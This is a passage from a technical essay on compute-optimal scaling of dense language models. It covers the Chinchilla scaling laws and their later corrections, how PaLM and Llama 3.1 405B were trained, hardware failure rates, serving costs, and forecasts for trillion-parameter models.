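Tripling the parameters therefore takes nine times the compute, because the model needs three times as many operations per token and three times as many tokens. Under the 2020 law, it would take about 4.5 times the compute. Developers who kept the training text at around 300 billion tokens used only three times the compute, which is why the step from GPT-3 to 530 billion parameters looked affordable.

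Hoffmann and colleagues used the training-curve method to estimate what compute-optimal models of various sizes would need. The last column compares each budget with the 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP that Megatron-Turing NLG took:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.21 × 10^20 | 1/7,100 |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.23 × 10^22 | 1/70 |
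| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.76 × 10^23 | 0.67 |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.85 × 10^24 | 4.5 |
| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 9.90 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 520 billion | 11.0 trillion | 3.43 × 10^25 | 40 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10^26 | 150 |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.30 × 10^28 | 15,000 |

The compute in the table closely follows the square law. From 175 billion to 520 billion, the parameter count grows by a factor of 2.97, whose square is 8.8, and the compute grows by a factor of 8.9. The largest rows are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 16 billion parameters.

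By the same rule, the compute that Smith and colleagues spent on Megatron-Turing NLG would have suited a model with roughly 80 billion parameters, trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. To make good use of 520 billion parameters, they would have needed 40 times as much compute. At the speed they measured on 2,240 GPUs, the run would have lasted about five years instead of 48 days. At the same price per operation, the cost would have risen from Epoch AI's estimate of $4 million to $160 million. They would also have needed 11 trillion tokens of text, but they had collected 339 billion.

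### Mistakes in the fit, and disputes about the ratio

DeepMind's published loss formula was wrong, although the paper's conclusion held up. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a figure in the paper and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. DeepMind's published values imply that the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new fit gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the program searching for the best values had stopped too early. DeepMind had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the formula's third term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The published formula had put the budget for a 520-billion-parameter model at 1.36 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the figure in the table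 above, and that estimate no longer has any support.

By the corrected formula, the 530-billion-parameter model, Megatron-Turing NLG, was trained on too little text for its size. The limited number of parameters accounts for 0.04 of its loss and the limited text for 0.14. Doubling the parameters would have lowered the loss by less than 0.01, while doubling the text, for the same additional compute, would have lowered it by 0.03. By this formula, a model with about 50 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with a third of the compute. The formula may also underestimate the larger model's loss. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit because the losses were far higher than the formula predicts, and Megatron-Turing NLG was not far above that ratio.

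The fixed-budget method has weaknesses too. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that it is biased, because the valley is not exactly a parabola when α and β differ, and because the tested sizes are often not centred on its lowest point. On data that Meta published for its Llama 3 models, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. This wasted only 6.5% of the compute, because the bottom of the valley is fairly flat. On DeepMind's own data, extended to Chinchilla's budget, the method wasted 38%, or 12.5% without the badly placed runs. Megatron-Turing NLG was much further from the best split, with about a sixth of the best number of tokens for its compute.

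Two other checks supported DeepMind's result. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15% from the sizes calculated from the models' dimensions. They repeated the fit with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 in all three. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that a team cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text if all its runs have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. DeepMind's runs ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter and passed their test, while 13 of the 24 published experiments they checked failed it.

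Researchers still disagree about whether the ratio stays at 20 for much larger budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit allows anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP and above. Three later papers analysed the same large set of training runs, known as Farseer, and reached different conclusions. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduced the data, concluded that the best ratio rises steadily with compute. Part of its evidence, the ratios of recent models such as Llama and Qwen, is weak because developers often exceed the optimal ratio on purpose to get a smaller model that is cheaper to use. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the ratio falls. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, on both this data and DeepMind's, which means the ratio is constant.

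Videau and colleagues' criticism is the most fundamental, because they reject the form of DeepMind's formula. Adding separate terms for parameters and text assumes that the benefit of more parameters doesn't depend on how much text the model sees. They found that it does, so they raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, as Kaplan and colleagues had done in 2020. On their own runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models' losses from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on DeepMind's original measurements, the new formula was about as accurate as the old one. In Videau and colleagues' runs, the best ratio also rises with compute instead of falling, so they conclude that the direction depends on the data and the model design.

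The uncertainty about the direction has only a modest effect on the square law. With the exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted, tripling the size of a dense model takes about 7 times the compute on the Farseer data and 11 times on their own data, compared with 9 times under the square law. Their coefficients also imply, for both datasets, that the compute used in the 530-billion-parameter run would have suited a model of very roughly 50 billion parameters. Even at 4 tokens per parameter, the lowest ratio in Besiroglu and colleagues' range, a 530-billion-parameter model would need about 2 trillion tokens, eight times as many as that run used.

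The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies only to a particular kind of text, tokenized in a particular way. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to the bytes of text, not the number of tokens, so the best ratio is lower for a vocabulary with longer tokens. The type of text matters more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compared models trained on code with the same compute, 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, and found a much lower loss at 150 tokens per parameter than at 20. If the ratio of 150 held at larger sizes, a compute-optimal dense code model with 520 billion parameters would need 78 trillion tokens.

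## PaLM 540B and Llama 3.1 405B: two later dense models

In April 2022, just after DeepMind published Chinchilla, Google announced PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, slightly more than Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 780 billion training tokens and 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM, about eight times the compute of GPT-3 and three times that of Megatron-Turing NLG. Nearly all the increase in compute over Megatron-Turing NLG came from training on more tokens. PaLM had 1.4 training tokens per parameter, up from 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG but still far below the 20 that DeepMind recommended.

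### PaLM: 6,144 chips and no pipeline

Google trained PaLM on two pods of 3,072 TPU v4 chips each. A fast dedicated network connects all the chips in a pod, so a layer can be split across more chips than one small server holds. According to *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), up to 12 chips shared each layer through tensor parallelism. Each pod had 256 such groups, for a total of 512, and each group processed different text. Google did not use pipeline parallelism, so the run had no bubble. DeepMind had trained Gopher as a four-stage pipeline across four pods of older TPUs.

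Twelve chips cannot hold 540 billion parameters. In the tests reported in *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022), the largest model that fitted on a v4-16 slice had 13.7 billion, and a v4-512 slice could hold 340 billion. PaLM's 12-chip groups must therefore have shared one stored copy of the parameters, much as replicas do under ZeRO-3. ZeRO-3 did badly in NVIDIA's tests on a model of this size because every GPU had to receive about a terabyte of parameters in each forward pass. Because 12 chips shared each layer in PaLM, each chip needed only a twelfth of the parameters, or 90 gigabytes. NVIDIA's engineers had suggested that combining ZeRO-3 with tensor parallelism might make it scale better, and PaLM is good evidence that they were right.

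Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, report that PaLM's training run used 57.8% of the chips' peak rate, the highest figure for a language model at that scale. This is hardware utilisation, which includes repeated operations, so it should be compared with Megatron-Turing NLG's hardware utilisation of 40%, not its model utilisation of 30%. PaLM's lack of a pipeline explains only part of the difference, since Megatron-Turing NLG would have reached roughly 46% without its pipeline bubble, which took about 12% of the time.

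Narang and Chowdhery also credit a change in the layer design. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward part needs the output of the attention part, so the chips must compute attention first. In PaLM both parts take the same input, so the chips can compute them together. In principle this also reduces communication, since the chips can sum both results in one all-reduce.

Given these figures and a peak of 275 teraFLOP/s per chip, the run would have taken at least 30 days if the chips recomputed nothing, and at least 40 days if they repeated the whole forward pass. That is 4.4 to 5.9 million chip-hours, not counting interruptions, compared with 2.6 million GPU-hours for Megatron-Turing NLG.

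PaLM beat the few-shot scores of earlier large models, including Chinchilla and Megatron-Turing NLG, on 28 of 29 English tasks. It also solved 58% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt contained eight examples with the reasoning written out. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on 7,500 such problems and combined with a calculator.

This doesn't show that 540 billion parameters were a good use of the compute, because PaLM used more than four times as much as Chinchilla. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with about 110 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with a little under 60% of PaLM's compute. The training text may also have mattered. In *OPT*, the paper on Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) note that PaLM did better than other models even after allowing for size,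 and guess that the main reason was better and more varied training text.

### Llama 3.1 405B: 15.6 trillion tokens

Meta released its largest dense model, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. It is smaller than PaLM but took 15 times as much compute to train. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 44 times the compute of Megatron-Turing NLG. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated that a compute-optimal dense model with 520 billion parameters would need 3.43 × 10^25 FLOP and 11 trillion tokens. Meta used more than both amounts, so it could have trained a compute-optimal dense model of more than 500 billion parameters, but it chose to build a smaller one.

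Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B with the fixed-budget method, using models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters and budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Extending the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

This estimate is less precise than it looks. Meta's published formula for the best number of training tokens, 0.29 × C^0.53, gives about 10.5 trillion tokens at the final compute budget, which would leave compute for roughly 600 billion parameters. Rounding cannot account for the whole gap between the two figures. Czech and colleagues' correction to Meta's data, described in the previous section, also points to about 600 billion, and the usual Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 560 billion. But choosing 405 billion probably raised the loss only slightly, since the loss changes slowly around the best size. Meta observed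 that the curve gets flatter as the budget grows, and gave this as its reason for settling on 405 billion.

Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3.1 405B over a mixture-of-experts model "to maximize training stability". The run had few loss spikes and needed no intervention, whereas the loss of Meta's earlier 546-billion-parameter model had spiked repeatedly. Both models were dense, so density does not explain the difference. The newer run started with a smaller batch, which Meta doubled twice during training, and it summed gradients in 32-bit precision.

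Meta split Llama 3.1 405B across GPUs in much the same way as Megatron-Turing NLG. Eight GPUs in a server shared each layer, and 16 servers formed the stages of a pipeline, so each replica took 128 GPUs. This arrangement seems to explain why the model has 126 layers. Sixteen stages of eight layers would make 128, but Meta removed one layer each from the first and last stages, which have extra work to do.

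Meta used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Model utilisation was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and fell to 41% on 16,384 with the same batch of 16 million tokens, because each replica then had only 16 passages to process per step. With so few passages, the GPUs in a simple 16-stage pipeline would have worked barely half the time. Meta used the interleaved schedule to reduce this idle time. It also freed memory as soon as the GPUs had finished with the data, so it could store the activations instead of recomputing them.

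Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists a total of 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. That is 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, or somewhat longer if part of the run used fewer. At the measured 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the operations would take 26.4 million GPU-hours, so about 14% of the time was spent on other things. Averaged over all the GPU-hours, model utilisation was about 35%.

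Training Llama 3.1 405B took 44 times as many operations as training Megatron-Turing NLG but only about 12 times as many GPU-hours. Averaged over all the GPU-hours, each H100 did about 3.7 times as much useful work per second as each A100 did in the earlier run.

### Hardware failures

Part of the missing 14% went to interruptions, since one failed GPU usually stops the whole job until it restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. If GPUs fail independently, a job on 16,000 of them stops 16,000 times as often as a job on one. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), which describes models with up to 180 billion parameters, points out that one day on 4,096 GPUs equals more than 11 years on one GPU.

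During 54 days of training the 405-billion-parameter model, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Its engineers had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, one about every three hours:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share of the 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
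| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

The shares here come from the counts. Meta's table gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which would be 126 interruptions, not 148. The counts are probably right, because they add up to exactly 419. If so, GPU faults of all kinds caused 64% of the interruptions, not the 58.7% given in Meta's text.

Individual GPUs in this run were quite reliable. Over the 54 days, the run used 21 million GPU-hours and had one unexpected interruption for every 51,000, which is almost six years of use for one GPU. At that rate, a server of eight GPUs would run for nearly nine months between interruptions.

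When a failure stops training, the GPUs lose the work they did since the last checkpoint, on average half a checkpoint interval's worth, and then sit idle while the software restarts. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the lost work but adds pauses. Meta shortened both the saving and the restarting. A checkpoint with the parameters and Adam's running averages takes about 5 terabytes, which Meta's storage system could write in a few seconds. Software handled all but three of the failures without significant help from engineers.

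Meta reports that useful training accounted for more than 90% of the elapsed time, so the 466 interruptions took at most 17 minutes each on average. If each had lasted an hour, they would have taken up more than a third of the time. Even so, 10% of the run's 30.84 million GPU-hours is 3.1 million, about as many as the entire Megatron-Turing NLG run used.

Two years earlier, Meta had trained OPT-175B with much less automation. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures over two months on 992 A100s. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed suspect servers and resumed from a checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers, nearly as many as the 124 in use, and estimate from this that there were over 70 automatic restarts as well. Separately, they had to restart from earlier checkpoints at a lower learning rate when the loss diverged.

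*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects similar records, including those for the open model BLOOM and for Acme, a cluster with over 1,000 GPUs. Dividing the GPU-hours by the number of failures makes runs of different sizes comparable:

| Run | GPUs | Hardware failures | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 A100s | 1 to 2 a week | 32,000 to 65,000 |
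| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | about 105 in two months | about 14,000 |
| Acme | over 1,000 A100s | one every 1 to 2 days | at least 24,000 to 48,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | about 330 in 54 days | about 65,000 |

Developers count failures differently, so only large differences mean much. At OPT's failure rate per GPU, Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs would have stopped about every 50 minutes, rather than every 2.7 hours. The failure rate per GPU clearly isn't fixed by the hardware. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs with 1,024 GPUs. The Llama 3 run used 16 times as many GPUs but had failures only about three times as often.

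A GPU can also return wrong numbers without reporting an error or stopping the job, a fault called silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions in the 54 days to it, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. The Falcon team traced most of its hardware failures to damaged GPU memory. These failures often gave no error code, so the team had to run test calculations at every start to find them.

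Developers also pay for spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve because hardware problems came up almost every week. Better recovery software further reduces lost training time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a system called ByteRobust that kept 9,600 GPUs training 97% of the time over three months.

Density has little to do with these failures. A mixture-of-experts run that used as many GPUs for as long would have the same ones. Dense models have more failures only because they need more operations than mixture-of-experts models of the same size, and therefore more GPUs or more days.

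### The cost of running a dense model

To generate each token of text, the GPUs running a dense model read all its parameters from memory, so the whole model has to stay loaded. At 2 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes. A server of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so Meta's engineers spread the model over two servers. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, those 16 GPUs would rent for about $44 an hour, even if few people were using them.

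The time needed to read the parameters from memory also limits how fast the model generates text. An H100 needs less than a millisecond for the 810 billion operations that one token takes, but it reads only about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory. Each of the 16 GPUs holds about 51 gigabytes of the model and needs 15 milliseconds to read them. The second server cannot start until the first has finished, so a token takes at least 30 milliseconds. One user therefore gets at most about 33 tokens per second when the model generates one token at a time. The GPUs can serve many users in the same pass, though, so they don't have to read the parameters separately for each user. The two servers can also work on different groups of requests at the same time. Meta found that this raised the total output, though each response took longer.

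Meta shrank the model by storing most of the feed-forward parameters, which make up about four-fifths of the model, in 8 bits instead of 16. It left the attention parameters at 16 bits. By that count the model takes up roughly 490 gigabytes and fits in one server. Compared with using two servers at 16 bits, this raised throughput by up to 50% when the model was reading a prompt. Early versions scored well on ordinary tests but occasionally produced corrupted responses, often because rare tokens such as dates led to very large intermediate values. Meta fixed this by capping the scaling factors used in the conversion.

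Newer GPUs also have more memory. When it announced support for Llama 3.1, NVIDIA reported that the 405-billion-parameter model fits in a single server with eight H200s, which succeeded the H100.

### Smaller models on more text

Running a dense model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, while training it on D tokens takes 6ND in total. Running the model has therefore used as much computation as training it once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or about 47 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. This gives a developer who expects heavy use a reason to make the model smaller than the compute-optimal size and train it on more text to compensate.

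Meta did this with the two smaller models in the family, which trained on about the same amount of text as the largest:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | GPU-hours | MMLU (exam questions) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1,900 | 1.46 million | 69.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 210 | 7.0 million | 83.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 30.84 million | 87.3 | 73.8 |

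Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as training Megatron-Turing NLG, but running it takes about 1/66 as many operations per token.

By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as a compute-optimal model with 175 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes 70% more compute to train (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP against 3.7 × 10^24), but in use it takes 140 billion operations per token instead of 350 billion. After about 12.5 trillion tokens of use, its total compute for training and use is lower than the larger model's. These figures are only a guide, because the formula comes from models with far fewer tokens per parameter. They also ignore memory, which would favour the smaller model even more, because at 16 bits its 140 gigabytes fit on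 two H100s and the larger model's 350 gigabytes need at least five.

Meta's engineers give the same reason for training the small models far past the compute-optimal point. They write that these models perform better than compute-optimal models that cost as much to run.

Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve its smaller models in the later training stages, a benefit that doesn't depend on how many customers can afford to run the large model. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter model on MMLU and 5.8 points higher on MATH, a modest lead for six times the compute.

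### Training speed on newer GPUs

Llama 3.1 405B also became a standard speed test. MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks run by the consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality target. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that in the June 2026 round, Microsoft Azure reached the target for Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes, using 8,192 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. That record covers only a short piece of training, about 965 GPU-hours compared with the 30.84 million Meta needed for the full model, so it is useful for comparing systems but doesn't predict how long a full run would take.

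The previous record was set in the November 2025 round, when 5,120 Blackwell GPUs took 10 minutes, according to NVIDIA, or about 850 GPU-hours. Azure's system was faster because it had 60% more GPUs, but it used about 13% more GPU-hours to reach the same target. The new record is therefore not evidence that training a large dense model became cheaper between the two rounds.

The November 2026 round left out the 405-billion-parameter test, and its largest dense model has 70 billion parameters. It was the first round to include Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Vera Rubin was 1.6 times as fast per GPU as the improved Blackwell Ultra at training Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.5 times as fast at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. It was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters,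 but only 1.4 and 1.6 times as fast on two smaller mixture-of-experts models, so dense models did not consistently gain less. Both dense tests used only 72 GPUs, the number in one Vera Rubin rack, so neither measures the delays from spreading a model like Llama 3.1 405B over thousands of GPUs.

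## Dense models of a trillion parameters and more: forecasts and recalculation

No developer has published test results for a dense model much larger than PaLM. Before PaLM appeared, engineers disagreed about whether anyone could train one. In 2021 a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft estimated that training a dense model with a trillion parameters would take 84 days. In January 2022 a different Microsoft team wrote that it was infeasible to train a dense model three to five times the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters. Both teams assumed very little training text, and that assumption matters more than their disagreement.

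### The 84-day estimate

The estimate in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* comes from one formula:

time ≈ 8 × N × D ÷ (number of GPUs × FLOP/s per GPU)

The factor is 8 instead of 6 because the GPUs repeat the forward pass to save memory. The model has 1.008 trillion parameters, and the team assumed 450 billion tokens and 3,072 A100s running at 163 teraFLOP/s each:

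8 × 1.008 × 10^12 × 4.5 × 10^11 ÷ (3,072 × 1.63 × 10^14) = 7.2 million seconds, or 84 days

That is about 6.2 million GPU-hours. The team measured the speed by running training steps of the full trillion-parameter model on Selene, with eight GPUs sharing each layer and 64 pipeline stages. One replica therefore took 512 GPUs, and the machine held six replicas. Each GPU ran as fast as it had with 530 billion parameters. So by 2021, neither memory nor communication prevented anyone from training a dense model of this size.

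The speed was optimistic for a real run, though. At the 126 teraFLOP/s that Smith and colleagues measured for Megatron-Turing NLG, the trillion-parameter run would take 109 days.

The 450 billion tokens are a much bigger problem, because they amount to only 0.45 per parameter. The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that the trillion-parameter model's loss would have been only about 0.03 lower than that of Megatron-Turing NLG, for 3.2 times the compute. A model with about 85 billion parameters could have matched the trillion-parameter model's loss using no more compute than Megatron-Turing NLG did. The formula probably also underestimates the larger model's loss, given how little text it would have been trained on. The 84 days were a fair estimate of how long the run would take, but the run would have been a poor use of compute.

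### "Three to five times" Megatron-Turing NLG

Rajbhandari and colleagues wrote that a dense model three to five times the size of Megatron-Turing NLG would be "infeasible within a reasonable timeframe". They based this on the roughly three months and 3 million GPU-hours that model took to train. The larger model would have 1.6 to 2.65 trillion parameters and, trained on the same amount of text, would take 9 to 15 million GPU-hours.

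The estimated training time depends on whether the three months or the GPU-hours are scaled up. Scaling up the three months gives 9 to 15 months. Scaling up the GPU-hours gives 9 to 15 million, which would occupy 2,240 GPUs for only about 6 to 9 months. On all 4,480 of Selene's GPUs, training would take 12 to 20 weeks if using more GPUs didn't reduce efficiency. At the $1.71 per A100-hour implied by the estimate for BLOOM, those GPU-hours would cost $15 million to $26 million.

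The claim holds for a team limited to half of one shared supercomputer, but not for anyone with more hardware. Three months later, Google announced PaLM, which took about three times as much compute as Megatron-Turing NLG, enough to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on the same 270 billion tokens. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* estimates that it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on 25,000 A100s, with a plausible range of 8 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. Even the low end is nearly twice what a model five times the size of Megatron-Turing NLG would have needed.

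Rajbhandari and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that increasing model size was no longer a feasible way to improve quality. They were right about parameters, but for a reason they didn't give. By the corrected formula, tripling the parameters while training on Megatron-Turing NLG's 270 billion tokens would have lowered the loss by only about 0.013. They proposed a mixture-of-experts model instead, which they expected to match a dense one with a fifth of the compute.

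### The same models with enough text

Training on about 20 tokens per parameter changes both forecasts greatly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that compute-optimal training of a one-trillion-parameter model takes 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens. That is 47 times as many tokens as in the 84-day estimate, so the same 3,072 A100s would need nearly eleven years.

The table below uses the square law to extend this budget to the sizes that Rajbhandari and colleagues called infeasible. It assumes H100s at 40% model utilisation, slightly below what Meta measured on Llama 3.1 405B, and the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour.

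| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Days on 100,000 H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | 89 million | 37 | $240 million |
| 1.6 trillion | 34 trillion | 3.2 × 10^26 | 225 million | 94 | $620 million |
| 2.65 trillion | 56 trillion | 8.9 × 10^26 | 630 million | 261 | $1.7 billion |

Meta's utilisation over the whole run, including interruptions, was nearer 35%, which would add about two weeks to the 94 days.

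In 2022 these runs were out of reach. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model needs about 15 times the compute of GPT-4 and over 370 times that of Megatron-Turing NLG. Developers have since used that much compute to train other models. *Compute-intensive models* estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, which it trained on 100,000 H100s and released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for its successor, Grok 4. The highest estimate as of December 2026, according to the statistics site Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September.

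| Training run | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal dense model for that budget |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 8.6 × 10^23 | about 80 billion parameters |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 400 billion |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | about 1.9 trillion |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 | about 2.7 trillion |

The last column shows the size of model that each compute budget could have trained, not the actual size of these models. Grok 3's compute would have been more than enough to train a model three times the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, and GPT-6 Astra's would have been just about enough for one five times the size.

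These comparisons are rough. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's totals include fine-tuning as well as pre-training, so the pre-training budgets were smaller. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident", such as Grok 3's, can be wrong by a factor of three. About half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of those are recent leading models, so larger runs may exist.

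The best ratio of tokens to parameters is just as uncertain at this scale. Besiroglu and colleagues give a range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the low end and 6 × 10^26 at the high end, both within GPT-6 Astra's budget. A model with 2.65 trillion parameters would need 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the high end, which exceeds that budget.

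Data centres are also getting bigger. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could do over 20 GPT-4-sized training runs each month. At that rate, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model would take about three weeks to train and the 2.65-trillion-parameter model about two months. Lee expected a single Microsoft site to reach 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

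### Is there enough text?

Enough text probably exists to train a dense model with a trillion parameters. inclusionAI's Ling-1T, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, was trained on more than 20 trillion tokens, which is close to the compute-optimal amount for a dense model with the same total parameter count. Ling-1T uses about 50 billion parameters on each token, so a dense model would need about 20 times as many operations to process the same text.

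The 34 trillion and 56 trillion tokens for the larger models are more than any developer discussed so far has disclosed using. Developers could repeat text, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Epoch AI's notes on GPT-4 cite unconfirmed reports that OpenAI trained it on the same text twice. Ling-1T's collection would have to be used twice for the 1.6-trillion-parameter model and three times for the largest. A repeated token presumably improves a model less than a new one, so repetition only partly substitutes for new text.

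A shortage of training data would do less damage than the token totals suggest. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens instead of 34 trillion raises the loss by only about 0.005. This estimate is extrapolated from experiments that used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute, but it agrees with the flat curves Meta saw as its budgets grew.

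Some developers have cited the shortage of text as a reason to build larger models. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *52B to 1T* that copyright and the spread of machine-written web pages may limit the supply of good text, and that this has increased interest in adding parameters. Once the amount of text is fixed, a bigger model is one of the few ways left to use more compute in pre-training, but the improvement is small for the compute required. With 20 trillion tokens, going from one trillion dense parameters to two would double the compute and lower the loss by about 0.007.

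### When adding GPUs stops helping

A developer with enough money and text still has to finish the run in a reasonable time, and beyond some point adding GPUs no longer shortens it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) simulated training runs to estimate that point in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, since a real test would take millions of GPUs.

The limit exists because splitting the work into smaller pieces reduces the arithmetic faster than it reduces the data movement. When a GPU multiplies its part of a matrix by the lists for a group of tokens, the work is like a block whose sides are the two dimensions of the matrix part and the number of tokens. The arithmetic grows with the block's volume, while the data that has to move grows with its surface area. If a developer spreads the work over eight times as many GPUs by halving every side, each GPU does an eighth of the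 arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, which is twice as much data per operation. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, so with 8-bit numbers each side of the block has to be about 900 long to keep the chip from sitting idle.

Wider layers or a larger batch make the blocks bigger. But models also get deeper as they grow, and layers have to run one after another. Batch size is limited too, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the largest useful batch grows only as the sixth root of training compute. For a dense model trained in three months on H100s, they estimated that utilisation starts to fall noticeably at around 10^28 FLOP, with a best guess of 2 × 10^28.

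A training run of 10^28 FLOP is far larger than any in the two forecasts. A compute-optimal dense model trained with that much compute has about 9 trillion parameters, 17 times as many as Megatron-Turing NLG. At 40% utilisation, training it would take about 3 million H100s for three months, at a rental cost of roughly $19 billion. Cost is therefore likely to limit a developer before data movement does.

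Latency also limits how large a model can be trained in a given time, however many GPUs are used. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that one matrix multiplication and its communication take at least 9 microseconds. A model with 100 layers does two multiplications per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, or 400 per step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion steps then fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.7 × 10^15 tokens, enough to train about 4 × 10^14 parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, using 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

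These limits depend heavily on the assumed batch size, because the compute a run can reach grows with its square. Under a more generous batch-size rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, utilisation falls at 3 × 10^33 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that rather optimistic. Their simulation is also optimistic because it ignores GPU failures. The conclusion for models of one to three trillion parameters stays the same, since their training compute is at least ten times below even the cautious limit.

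### Dense models above 540 billion parameters

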